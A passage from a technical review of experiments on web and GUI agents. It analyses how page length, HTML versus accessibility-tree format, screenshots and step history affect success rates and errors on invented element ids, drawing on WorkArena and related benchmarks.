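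Crowded screens are normal on phones as well. *Less is More* (2025) reports averages of 56 and 180 elements per screenshot in two widely used collections. Successful clicks must therefore often happen on crowded screens too, but a list of failures leaves them out.

Test scores allow a fairer comparison. Jin and colleagues ran three models on ScreenSpot-V2, which has ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, and on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has very high-resolution screens from professional software. The scores are the percentage of targets located correctly, before any of the extra training that Jin and colleagues tested:

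| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.2 | 22.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 81.9 | 38.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 86.6 | 43.8 |

The drop is large, but the tests differ in more than resolution, because professional programs also have unfamiliar icons and small controls. Even within ScreenSpot-Pro, the high-resolution test, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy varied widely with the kind of software. It located 63.0% of targets in office programs and 31.6% in operating-system screens.

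*AutoGUI-v2* measures crowding more directly and points the other way. For a target of width *W* and height *H*, it uses a window three times as wide and three times as high, centred on the target, and counts the other elements whose centres fall inside. It then divides the targets into three groups by this count. All 20 models in the test were more accurate in the densest group than in the sparsest. These are four of the stronger ones:

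| Model | Sparse | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.9 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 64.2 | 64.2 | 75.4 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 65.4 | 57.9 | 67.0 |

The paper's explanation is that neighbouring elements help a model work out what a control does. An icon in a row of text-formatting buttons is easier to interpret than the same icon alone. This is plausible, especially since the test's instructions describe a control's function rather than its appearance.

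But the count also tends to be higher for larger targets, because the window has an area of 9*WH*. The window covers 3,600 square pixels for an icon of 20 by 20 pixels and 72,000 for a button of 200 by 40 pixels. If elements were spread evenly over the screen, the button would have about twenty times as many neighbours as the icon. The button is also much easier to hit, so some of the advantage in the dense group could come from target size. The count covers only the area around the target, so it is a poor measure of how much the whole screen holds.

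The two results are compatible. Models do much worse on high-resolution professional screens, but there is no good evidence that extra elements alone cause the drop. A test would keep the target the same size and add elements around it.

### Screens without the target

The scores above all come from screens that contain the target, so a model that gives the wrong point has missed a real element. These scores don't measure how readily a model would invent one. Testing that requires a request that cannot be met on the given screen, as with the "Heavy shoulder" column in *MIRAGE-Bench*.

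*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes how to produce such requests for screenshots. A language model rewrites a valid instruction so that it contradicts the image, for example by asking for a blue button when the only button is red. The correct response is to stop and report failure. Any click is wrong, so the test works for coordinates as well as element ids.

An agent can correctly handle a missing target only if its instructions let it report that the target is absent. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes software that turns video tutorials into training examples for agents. One of its prompts includes a field for reporting absence, but also tells the model to prefer "present" and give its best guess whenever there is a plausible match. A second, more cautious pass allows the model to report absence instead of inferring a position from the usual layout of such screens,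 and another model checks uncertain answers against a close-up of the proposed spot. A model that follows the first prompt will sometimes return a point for a button that isn't there, partly because the prompt encouraged it to guess.

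## The same tasks with short and long page descriptions

Testing whether long pages cause more failures requires an experiment in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with short and long page descriptions. A collection of failed runs is not enough. Enomoto and colleagues ran such an experiment with eleven models and 330 WorkArena L1 tasks. Each agent had fifteen steps per task and saw only the current page, as either an accessibility tree or HTML. With GPT-5.1, the input averaged about 6,700 tokens per step with the tree and 56,700 with HTML.

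They also varied how much four of the models could reason before acting. They set Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget, the number of tokens it may use for reasoning, to 128 or 16,384. GPT-5.1 and the two gpt-oss models have a low and a high setting instead.

| Model | Type | Tree (%) | HTML (%) | Change (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | Proprietary | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 | 3.7 |
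| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 | Proprietary | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, low | Proprietary | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 128 | Proprietary | 28.5 | 34.5 | +6.0 | 3.6 |
| o3-mini, high | Proprietary | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | Open | 22.7 | 25.5 | +2.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | 0.6 |
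| gpt-oss-20b, low | Open | 20.0 | 18.2 | −1.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Open | 45.0 | 39.8 | −5.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | Open | 33.2 | 26.1 | −7.1 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | Open | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | Open | 33.6 | 24.8 | −8.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Open | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | Open | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 | 3.7 |

The success rates come from Enomoto and colleagues, and the standard errors are calculated from those rates. Most proprietary models did better with HTML and most open models did worse. The exceptions were the proprietary o3-mini, which lost 7.6 points, and the open Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, which gained a little.

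### How much of this could be luck

The standard error is a measure of how far a change would typically stray through luck alone. If all runs are independent and the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/330 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/330 )

For gpt-oss-20b on its high setting, this gives a standard error of √(0.464 · 0.536/330 + 0.276 · 0.724/330) = 0.037, or 3.7 points. The model's loss of 18.8 points is about five standard errors. By a common rule of thumb, a change of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be luck.

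By that rule, the gains of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 on both settings and Gemini with the large budget are real, and so are the losses of gpt-oss-20b on high, gpt-oss-120b on low and Llama-3.1-70B. The losses of o3-mini, gpt-oss-120b on high and Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking are almost exactly two standard errors. The other changes are smaller, except for Llama-3.1-8B's gain, for which the formula is unreliable. That gain is four successes against none, a split that would occur by chance about one time in eight. So two of the three exceptions may be noise, and o3-mini is borderline.

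With fifteen comparisons, it is also more likely that at least one change looks significant by chance. A stricter threshold that allows for this is about three standard errors, and only four changes exceed it: the gains by GPT-5.1 on high and by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the losses by gpt-oss-20b on high and by Llama-3.1-70B. The change for Gemini with the large budget falls just short.

The runs are not independent, because both page descriptions were tested on the same tasks, and some tasks are easy or hard with either description. The simple formula therefore probably overstates the error for these 33 task types. Drouin and colleagues resampled runs within each task type and estimated a standard error of 1.5 points for GPT-4o's success rate, whereas the formula gives 2.7. But the experiment provides less evidence about other kinds of task than the number of runs suggests, because ten versions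 of one task type tend to succeed or fail together.

### "Weaker" at what?

How well a model does these tasks with short pages doesn't predict how its success rate changes with long ones. Four models in the table had almost the same success rate with the tree, between 45.0% and 46.7%. With HTML, Gemini with the large budget gained 11.2 points, while Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking lost 5.2, gpt-oss-120b lost 7.9 and gpt-oss-20b lost 18.8. Enomoto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that compact descriptions suit less capable models and detailed ones suit more capable models.

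The missing factor may be skill with long inputs. Enomoto and colleagues suggest this for o3-mini, which they describe as older and more compact than the other proprietary models. The guess is reasonable, but that skill would have to be measured separately, because calling a model "weaker" on the basis of its poor results with HTML doesn't explain those results.

They also report that within a model family, HTML tends to hurt the smaller model's performance more. This is true of gpt-oss on the high setting and of the Qwen Thinking models, though the Qwen difference is well within the noise. On the low setting, gpt-oss-20b lost less than gpt-oss-120b. Llama-3.1-70B lost most of its successes, while Llama-3.1-8B had none to begin with.

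Some of the losses may have occurred simply because pages were too long for the models. Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss accept about 128,000 tokens, and WorkArena pages can be much longer than their average of 56,700. If a page did not fit, either the software would have had to shorten it or the step would have failed. A model given a page with its end missing may well name an element that is not in its input.

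### The thinking budget

More reasoning helped every model that had two settings, with either page description. What matters here is whether it helped more with HTML:

| Model | Gain from more thinking, tree | Gain from more thinking, HTML | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +17.0 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +13.1 | +14.0 | +0.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +26.4 | +9.4 | −17.0 |

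Enomoto and colleagues claim that thinking amplifies the benefit of HTML, based on results from GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Each difference in the last column combines four success rates, so its standard error is larger, about 5 points. Neither model's difference reaches two standard errors, nor does their average of 7.0 points, which has a standard error of 3.8. The claim may be true, but confirming it would take more runs.

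The only difference that clearly exceeds the noise is in the opposite direction. With more thinking, gpt-oss-20b's success rate rose from 20.0% to 46.4% on trees but only from 18.2% to 27.6% on HTML. It seems the model could use extra reasoning to plan a task but not to cope with a long page, so more thinking does not always solve the problem of long inputs.

### Which tasks changed

Enomoto and colleagues also split each change by kind of task. They express the parts as points of the overall score, which convert to numbers of tasks when multiplied by 3.3:

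| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1, high | Gemini, 16,384 | gpt-oss-20b, high | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List filtering | 60 | +39 | +29 | +20 | +3 | 0 |
| List sorting | 60 | 0 | +22 | +18 | −7 | −3 |
| Dashboards | 40 | +5 | +10 | +11 | +1 | −9 |
| Forms | 50 | +4 | −6 | −6 | −18 | −8 |
| Service catalog | 90 | 0 | +2 | −3 | −37 | −20 |
| Knowledge base | 10 | 0 | +1 | −3 | −4 | −8 |
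| Menus | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **330** | **+48** | **+58** | **+37** | **−62** | **−48** |

With HTML, the stronger models gained almost entirely on lists and dashboards, while gpt-oss-20b lost mostly on the service catalog and forms. Overall scores don't show this difference between tasks. GPT-5.1 on its low setting gained 8.8 points overall but completed 15 fewer of the 50 form tasks. Long pages can therefore hurt a strong model too, on tasks where the extra detail doesn't help.

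The catalog tasks come closest to testing the effect of length here. Switching from the tree to HTML made almost no difference to the three strongest models on these tasks, which suggests that the tree already contains what an agent needs to place an order. For gpt-oss-20b, the switch therefore added a lot of text but little useful information, and the model completed 37 fewer orders. This is good evidence that the extra text did harm, although the cause could be its length or its content.

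The step limit may have made the harm look worse. Drouin and colleagues warn that some WorkArena tasks can need more than fifteen steps, and Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list thirty as the suggested limit for L1. With a limit of fifteen, an agent that needs thirteen steps to fill in a form would fail if it also made three clicks on nonexistent elements, even if it recovered each time.

The figures for two models in this breakdown are wrong. For Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the changes by kind of task add up to −50.6 points, but its overall change was −5.2. For Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, they add up to −40.2, but its overall change was −7.1. The breakdown shows the larger model losing 33.6 points on catalog tasks, which is impossible because those tasks make up only 27.3% of the benchmark.

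The Qwen Thinking models may have attempted each task twice. Their rates of 45.0%, 39.8% and 33.2% do not correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 330, but they do fit 660 runs. Every other rate in the comparison fits 330, such as those for gpt-oss-20b on high, which correspond to 153 and 91 successes. The breakdown could have subtracted two runs' worth of successes with the tree from one run's worth with HTML, which would give losses of about 50 and 40 points. This is a guess, but the breakdown for these two models is unusable even if it is wrong.

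### Tags and indentation

In the main comparison, the tree and the HTML also differed in notation. The tree used indentation to show how elements were nested, while the HTML used opening and closing tags. Training data contains a lot of tagged text, so the tags might have helped some models do better with HTML.

Enomoto and colleagues checked this with four models by writing both descriptions in both notations. HTML still helped the two stronger models and hurt the two gpt-oss models, but the notation also had a large effect. When both descriptions used tags, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML shrank from 17.5 to 13.3 points, because adding tags to the tree raised the model's success rate with it to 60.0%. When both used indentation, Gemini's gain was only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

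Indented HTML, which presents the same content without tags, also lowered the success rate from 27.6% to 14.8% for gpt-oss-20b, from 38.8% to 26.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 56.7% to 48.2% for Gemini. These drops are as large as many of the differences between tree and HTML. How well a model handles a page evidently depends on the page's format as well as on how much it contains.

### Invented ids and blocked clicks

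To find out why HTML helped some models and hurt others, Enomoto and colleagues counted failed actions by the browser's error messages. They did this for GPT-5.1 and Gemini on both settings, and for gpt-oss-20b on high. These are the changes they describe when HTML replaced the tree:

| Model | All grounding errors | Not-found errors | Blocked clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high and low | Fewer | Nearly unchanged | Fewer |
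| Gemini, 16,384 | Fewer | No large rise | Fewer |
| Gemini, 128 | Fewer | Sharp rise | Fewer |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | More | Sharp rise | Fewer |

Enomoto and colleagues call blocked clicks "intercepted" errors. They conclude that long inputs make weaker models invent ids, and that a more capable model or a larger thinking budget suppresses this.

The stronger models had lower error totals because fewer of their clicks were blocked, which is unrelated to inventing elements. GPT-5.1 named nonexistent ids about as often with HTML as with the tree. The experiment therefore offers evidence that long pages can make some models invent more ids, but no evidence that they make other models invent fewer.

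Gemini is the most informative case because it allows a comparison of reasoning budgets within one model, whereas GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-20b differ in training, size and much else. Gemini's not-found errors rose sharply with a budget of 128 tokens but not with 16,384. The results also show that a model can invent more ids without completing fewer tasks, since Gemini with the smaller budget completed 114 tasks with HTML and 94 with the tree.

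There is less evidence about weaker models. Enomoto and colleagues analyzed only one, gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning effort. They chose it because HTML reduced its performance the most, which makes it a poor guide to the other weaker models. Llama-3.1-70B, which dropped from 60 successes to 12, might have made quite different errors. For example, it could have clicked on real but wrong elements or stopped before finishing.

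The errors are also totals, not rates, and agents that fail tend to take more steps. As a rough estimate, if a successful run takes eight steps on average and a failed one takes all fifteen, gpt-oss-20b took about 3,900 steps with the tree (153 successes and 177 failures) and about 4,300 with HTML (91 successes and 239 failures). That 11% increase could explain a small rise in errors but not a doubling. For GPT-5.1 on high, the same assumptions give 11% fewer steps with HTML, which would slightly lower its total without any change in how it chooses elements.

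Repeated clicks are a bigger worry, because the totals include them. If HTML makes gpt-oss-20b more likely to keep clicking one nonexistent id, its not-found errors could rise sharply while the number of ids it invents stays the same.

### The z-index hypothesis

Blocked clicks fell for every model in the analysis, and they fell most for the stronger models. In a typical example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an agent tries to click the "Google Search" button while the list of suggested searches covers it. The accessibility tree contains both the button and the list but doesn't show that one covers the other.

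Enomoto and colleagues suspect that z-index, the number that sets which elements lie on top, explains the drop. The HTML in their experiment included it. If a dialog has a z-index of 1,000 and the form behind it has 1, a model can work out that the dialog is probably in front and close it before clicking anything in the form. They say they did not test this hypothesis by removing the z-index values.

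Z-index alone doesn't show whether two elements overlap, because that also depends on their positions and sizes. A model could also recognize a pop-up window without using z-index, since developers often give it a class name such as "modal" in the HTML.

For gpt-oss-20b, an even simpler explanation is that steps are limited and each produces at most one error. An agent that uses more steps on ids that don't exist has fewer left in which something could block a click.

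Even if z-index does prevent blocked clicks, it can't account for most of the gain in success. A screenshot shows directly what covers what, and Enomoto and colleagues also tested the tree together with a screenshot, which added only about 700 tokens:

| Model | Gain from adding a screenshot | Gain from switching to HTML |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.2 | +14.6 |
| GPT-5.1, high | +3.9 | +17.5 |
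| Gemini, 16,384 | +3.0 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.1, low | +6.7 | +8.8 |
| Gemini, 128 | +4.2 | +6.0 |

For the three set-ups that gained the most from HTML, the gain from the screenshot was between a twelfth and about a quarter as large. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini with less thinking, the screenshot gave most of the gain that HTML did, although none of the screenshot gains exceeds two standard errors. The comparison is imperfect because a model may see an overlap in an image without knowing which id belongs to which element. Still, if hidden buttons had been the main obstacle, screenshots should have helped more.

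The results by task type suggest the same thing. Reading a number off a dashboard takes few clicks, so the gains on those tasks probably came from information in the HTML rather than from better clicking.

In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto and colleagues studied which parts of a WorkArena page agents need. They took steps from successful runs and removed pieces of the HTML to find the smallest sets whose loss made the agent fail. Of the 59 sets they found, 30.5% included visible text, 22.0% the `value` attribute, 16.9% `id` and 10.2% `class`. The `style` attribute, which can set an element's z-index, is not among the five most common attributes, the fifth of which appeared in 3.4% of the sets. This suggests that losing z-index information rarely makes a run fail, though the information could still help prevent blocked clicks, because an agent can recover from one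 and still succeed.

In one of the 59 cases, a filtering task, the agent had to choose "assignment group" in a menu with the id `a1141`. When the researchers shortened the page slightly by removing only the HTML class names of a neighbouring menu, `a1176`, the agent made a wrong-element error, clicking a "choose field" link instead. The class names had apparently helped it tell which menu to use.

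### Length and content change together

HTML is longer than the tree, and it also includes layout, class names, hidden elements and the ids of many elements that the tree leaves out. Any of these differences could cause a rise in invented ids.

The difference in content also depends on the website. Vardanyan notes that on sites whose developers neglected accessibility, the tree hides important controls or lists them in a confusing order. WorkArena's pages are full of non-standard components, so their trees may be unusually poor and their HTML unusually helpful. The tests in *Region4Web* use WebArena, whose websites have consistently good trees, so a model that gains from HTML on WorkArena might gain nothing from it there.

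Researchers have tried to separate the effects of length and content in experiments outside the browser, with conflicting results. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on those multiple-choice questions fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not read it but the facts still counted as thousands of positions away. They concluded that length itself harms performance.

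The effect varied a lot between models. With 30,000 tokens of spaces added, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the multiple-choice questions and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. On school mathematics problems, Gemini scored 6.2 points higher with the spaces than without them.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that spaces and masking are not neutral. Masking leaves long gaps between positions, and such gaps never occur in training. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small open models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96 to 99% of the time when the rest of the 32,000 tokens was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy dropped to around 50%.

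What did hurt was competition. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on texts of 8,000 tokens or more. In shorter texts, where Liu could separate the causes, almost all the damage came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. Codes for other things mattered little. The reason lies in how these models divide their attention. The share that goes to the right sentence is

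*a*\* = e^(*s*\*) / ( e^(*s*\*) + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ) )

where *s*\* is the score the model gives the right sentence, and the *s*ⱼ are its scores for everything else in the text. Thousands of words with low scores add little to the sum. A few rivals with scores close to *s*\* can take most of the attention away.

A web agent faces a similar problem when it has to find the id that belongs to a label. On the laptop page, the accessibility tree connects the word "Quantity" with only one id, `a193`, which belongs to the text box. In the HTML, the word is inside a separate label element with the id `a192`. The HTML of a real page has many more ids that an agent could confuse in this way, so Liu's result is a reason to expect agents to have trouble with HTML for reasons that have little to do with its length.

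But this kind of competition should lead an agent to choose the wrong element on the page, because the competing ids exist. It doesn't obviously explain why gpt-oss-20b named so many ids that were not on the page. Liu's models are also very small, and the task is simple lookup. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of spaces cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, although ordinary neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

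### An experiment that would isolate length

To find out what length does to a web agent, researchers would have to lengthen the accessibility tree without adding anything relevant. They could insert neutral text between its lines until each page is as long as its HTML. A further version could use unneeded elements with ids of their own in place of the neutral text:

| Page description | Average tokens | What changes from the row above |
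|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 6,700 | |
| Tree with neutral text between the lines | 56,700 | Length |
| Tree with unneeded elements from the same page | 56,700 | Competing ids |
| HTML | 56,700 | Layout, class names and other markup |

All four should use the same notation, because tags and indentation matter so much. The neutral text should contain no ids, and it should be readable, because spaces and masking seem to cause problems themselves. Researchers should also spread it evenly, so that the right element stays at the same relative depth in the page.

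If invented ids became more common in the second row, the cause would be length. If they became more common only in the third row, the cause would be the large number of other ids. An increase only with HTML would suggest that the markup was the cause.

Full runs measure this noisily because one early mistake changes every later page. It would be better to save the inputs from a set of steps, as Zhang and colleagues did for *MIRAGE-Bench*, and have each model choose one action for every version of each input. Loops could not then inflate the share of inputs at which the model names a missing element. Comparing the chosen element with the right one would also catch wrong-element errors.

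Measuring the effect on success would still require full runs, on many more tasks than the 330 in the original experiment. If runs are independent and success rates are near 45%, a study needs about 1,500 runs with each type of page description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

### Newer models

Newer models have surpassed all eleven models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current models. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same agent software, but only using accessibility trees, with or without screenshots. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites the finding as a counterpoint to work on shortening pages but does not retest it.

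The second study by Enomoto and colleagues, which tested ways of shortening HTML, comes closest to a follow-up. Qwen3.5-122B, a newer open model, completed 48.5% of 33 WorkArena tasks with full HTML, averaged over two runs. It completed 36.4% when the researchers halved the page by keeping little more than the HTML elements that also appear in the accessibility tree. No open model in the first experiment did as well with HTML as this one, and the extra content seems to have helped it. But the difference is four tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the full-HTML result alone runs from 31.8% to 65.2%.

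## Experiments with longer histories instead of longer pages

An agent's input also grows when its software keeps a record of earlier steps. The effect of this longer history depends heavily on what it contains. This suggests that length alone does not make weaker models invent elements, because a long history should then hurt their performance about as much as a long page does.

### Keeping earlier pages

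Enomoto and colleagues reran their 330 WorkArena tasks with agents that saw the accessibility trees of the previous four or nine steps as well as the current one. In a further version, the nine-step history stored only the characters that had changed since the page before. With GPT-5.1, the average input rose from 6,720 tokens without history to 26,184 with four old pages and 39,011 with nine. Storing only the changes brought the last figure down to 13,670. These are the success rates in percent:

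| Model | No history | 4 pages | 9 pages | 9 pages, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1 | 53.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 128 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 33.6 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
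| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 20.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.2 |

Every model did better with nine full pages of history than with none. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, and only Gemini's 10.9-point gain with the small thinking budget clearly exceeds two standard errors. But the average gain across the nine rows is 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the overall benefit is probably real.

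Length does not easily explain the result for gpt-oss-20b on high. The model lost 18.8 points when HTML replaced the tree but gained 2.4 when its input included up to nine earlier pages. The HTML input was longer on average, but the history grew from no earlier pages at the first step to nine at the tenth, so late in a run the input with history must have reached roughly 60,000 tokens, slightly more than the HTML average. If inputs of that length were enough to make the model fail, the history should have lowered its score.

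Old pages may do little harm because they mostly repeat the current one. *Region4Web* reports that 78.0% of consecutive actions in Mind2Web's human recordings took place on the same page, and that the DOM did not change in 52.9% of those steps. On an unchanged page, an old tree should give the order button the same id as the current tree, so an agent that copies the id from the old tree still presses the right button. The repetition also explains why storing only the changes saves so many tokens. That version gained 3.7 points on average with about a third of the tokens.

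Enomoto and colleagues tried to explain why history helps by measuring how often agents repeated actions. Repetition tended to fall when they added history, especially for models with little room to think, and agents that repeated less completed more tasks. This makes sense, because an agent that can't see earlier pages has trouble telling whether its last click changed anything. But lower repetition is only correlated with success, and an agent can repeat itself less without doing better. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares a step-by-step agent, which repeated about 21% of its actions, with one that plans the whole task in advance, which repeated 19%. The planning agent took more steps, and its failures often came from plans that drifted off course.

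What the history contains also matters. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), a small screenshot-based agent did better when it kept its own past reasoning. Keeping old screenshots lengthened the input but helped little and may have hurt performance.

Enomoto and colleagues tested history only with accessibility trees and runs of up to fifteen steps. Their breakdown of browser errors does not cover the history runs, so it is unknown whether agents named fewer nonexistent elements or simply wasted fewer steps.

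### Filling the history with other tasks

The experiment in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* seems to contradict this. The researchers took 56 live-website tasks that an agent had already completed and split each into two parts. The second part leaves out a detail the agent has to remember from the first. For example, the first part might ask for hotels near a particular airport and the second for restaurants near "that airport".

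Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. The records contained the agent's thoughts, actions, reflections and web addresses, but not the pages themselves. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% and o4-mini's from 46.2% to 21.2%.

After inserting the unrelated tasks, the researchers also moved the agent to the website where the last one had ended, so the length of the history was not the only change. To succeed, the agent had to notice that it was on the wrong website, find the original task far back in its history, and ignore several more recent ones. In one example, it should have looked for a map of a Six Flags amusement park in Mexico, but the last inserted task concerned restaurants on Yelp, and the agent tended to keep looking for restaurants. The drop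 therefore reflects both the longer history and the difficulty of recalling the original task.

The researchers recorded how often agents got back to the right site, which allows a rough separation. The figures are averages over all the lengths tested, up to 75,000 tokens for Llama 4 and 150,000 for the others:

| Model | Returned to the right site (%) | Completed the task (%) | Completed, among those that returned (%) |
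|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 52.0 | 25.1 | 48 |
| o4-mini | 59.1 | 21.7 | 37 |
| Llama 4 | 60.0 | 17.1 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.0 | 7.0 | 25 |

When o4-mini returned to the right site, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 46.2% without the unrelated tasks. More than half of the drop in its overall success rate therefore came from runs that never returned to the site. For GPT-4.1, the share was about half. These estimates are uncertain because agents may have returned mainly on the easier tasks. Some also returned with only part of the information. One agent retained the instruction to search for cruises on Carnival's website but lost the route, from Miami to the Bahamas.

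Loops were the most common outcome for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, at 44.3% and 43.2% of runs. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often ran out of steps without looping, in many cases because they were exploring the wrong part of a site or the wrong site. The prompt told agents not to repeat their last action and explained how to get out of a loop, but this rarely helped.

The mix of outcomes showed no clear trend as the history grew. This doesn't support the idea that longer inputs cause one particular kind of mistake, but the categories are too broad to rule it out. For example, an agent stuck in a loop could be clicking a button that doesn't exist or a real one that does nothing.

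The researchers also asked the models to summarize the relevant history before each action, which modestly improved success at 150,000 tokens for three of them. The summary made the input longer, so the improvement must have come from making the right information easier to find. A cleaner test of length would keep the same unrelated records in the history, but leave the agent on the right site and state the second part of the task in full.

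### Larger workplaces and longer logs

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the instructions fixed and enlarged the environment around them. They built 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course announcements and emails into a spreadsheet. The agents used software tools instead of web pages. The size of an environment is the number of tokens an agent would read if it retrieved everything relevant, from 8,000 to 256,000. Each model attempted five versions of every task at each size. These are some of the success rates in percent:

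| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

All five models did much worse in larger environments. Part of the decline came from context windows that were too small, because the software cut the oldest text when the input no longer fit. But Gemini's context window was more than large enough, and it still succeeded less than half as often as in smaller environments.

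Larger environments also mean more work. An agent that has to list exams for more courses has more chances to get one wrong, even if the instructions are the same. In one failure, the agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200. It retrieved the first 100, found no match and stopped. This mistake would not have shown up in a shop small enough to fit in one reply.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gives a model many small items to process in one prompt and separates the effect of the number of items from the effect of text length. Adding irrelevant text, marked as such, lengthened the average item from about 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed broadly similar when the number of items was the same.

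Zeng and colleagues also observed a copying error that resembles giving a wrong element id. A model correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later wrote it as 2.46. They found such errors more often in long inputs but did not publish a count.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, held total length fixed and varied where the answer was. They simulated an agent playing a guessing game in which it queries a database, guesses a hidden Pokémon and receives feedback on each guess. Models then answered questions about the logs, which ranged from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, without taking any actions themselves. The logs came in two formats, one with many rounds and short database replies, the other with fewer rounds and long replies. For each kind of question, the researchers calculated how much of the log a model has to go through to find and combine the evidence. These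 are GPT-4.1's results on logs of about 128,000 tokens:

| Log format | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2 |
| Short replies | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3 |
| Short replies | Database replies | 3,041 | 36.0 |
| Long replies | Database replies | 11,440 | 25.3 |

Total length cannot explain these differences because it was the same in all four rows. The amount of text a model had to search fits the pattern better, but the type of question also varied. Some questions required a simple count, and others required the two entries after a particular name in a list.

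In one task, models had to work out which items appeared in several lists. GPT-4.1 succeeded in roughly 30 to 40% of cases on the shorter logs with real Pokémon names. When Fang and colleagues replaced the names with codes such as `Item_84`, the success rates of nearly all models fell close to zero. The researchers suspect that familiar names had let the models rely on prior knowledge. The result is relevant to element ids, which are also arbitrary labels.

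### Filler that leaves the task easy to find

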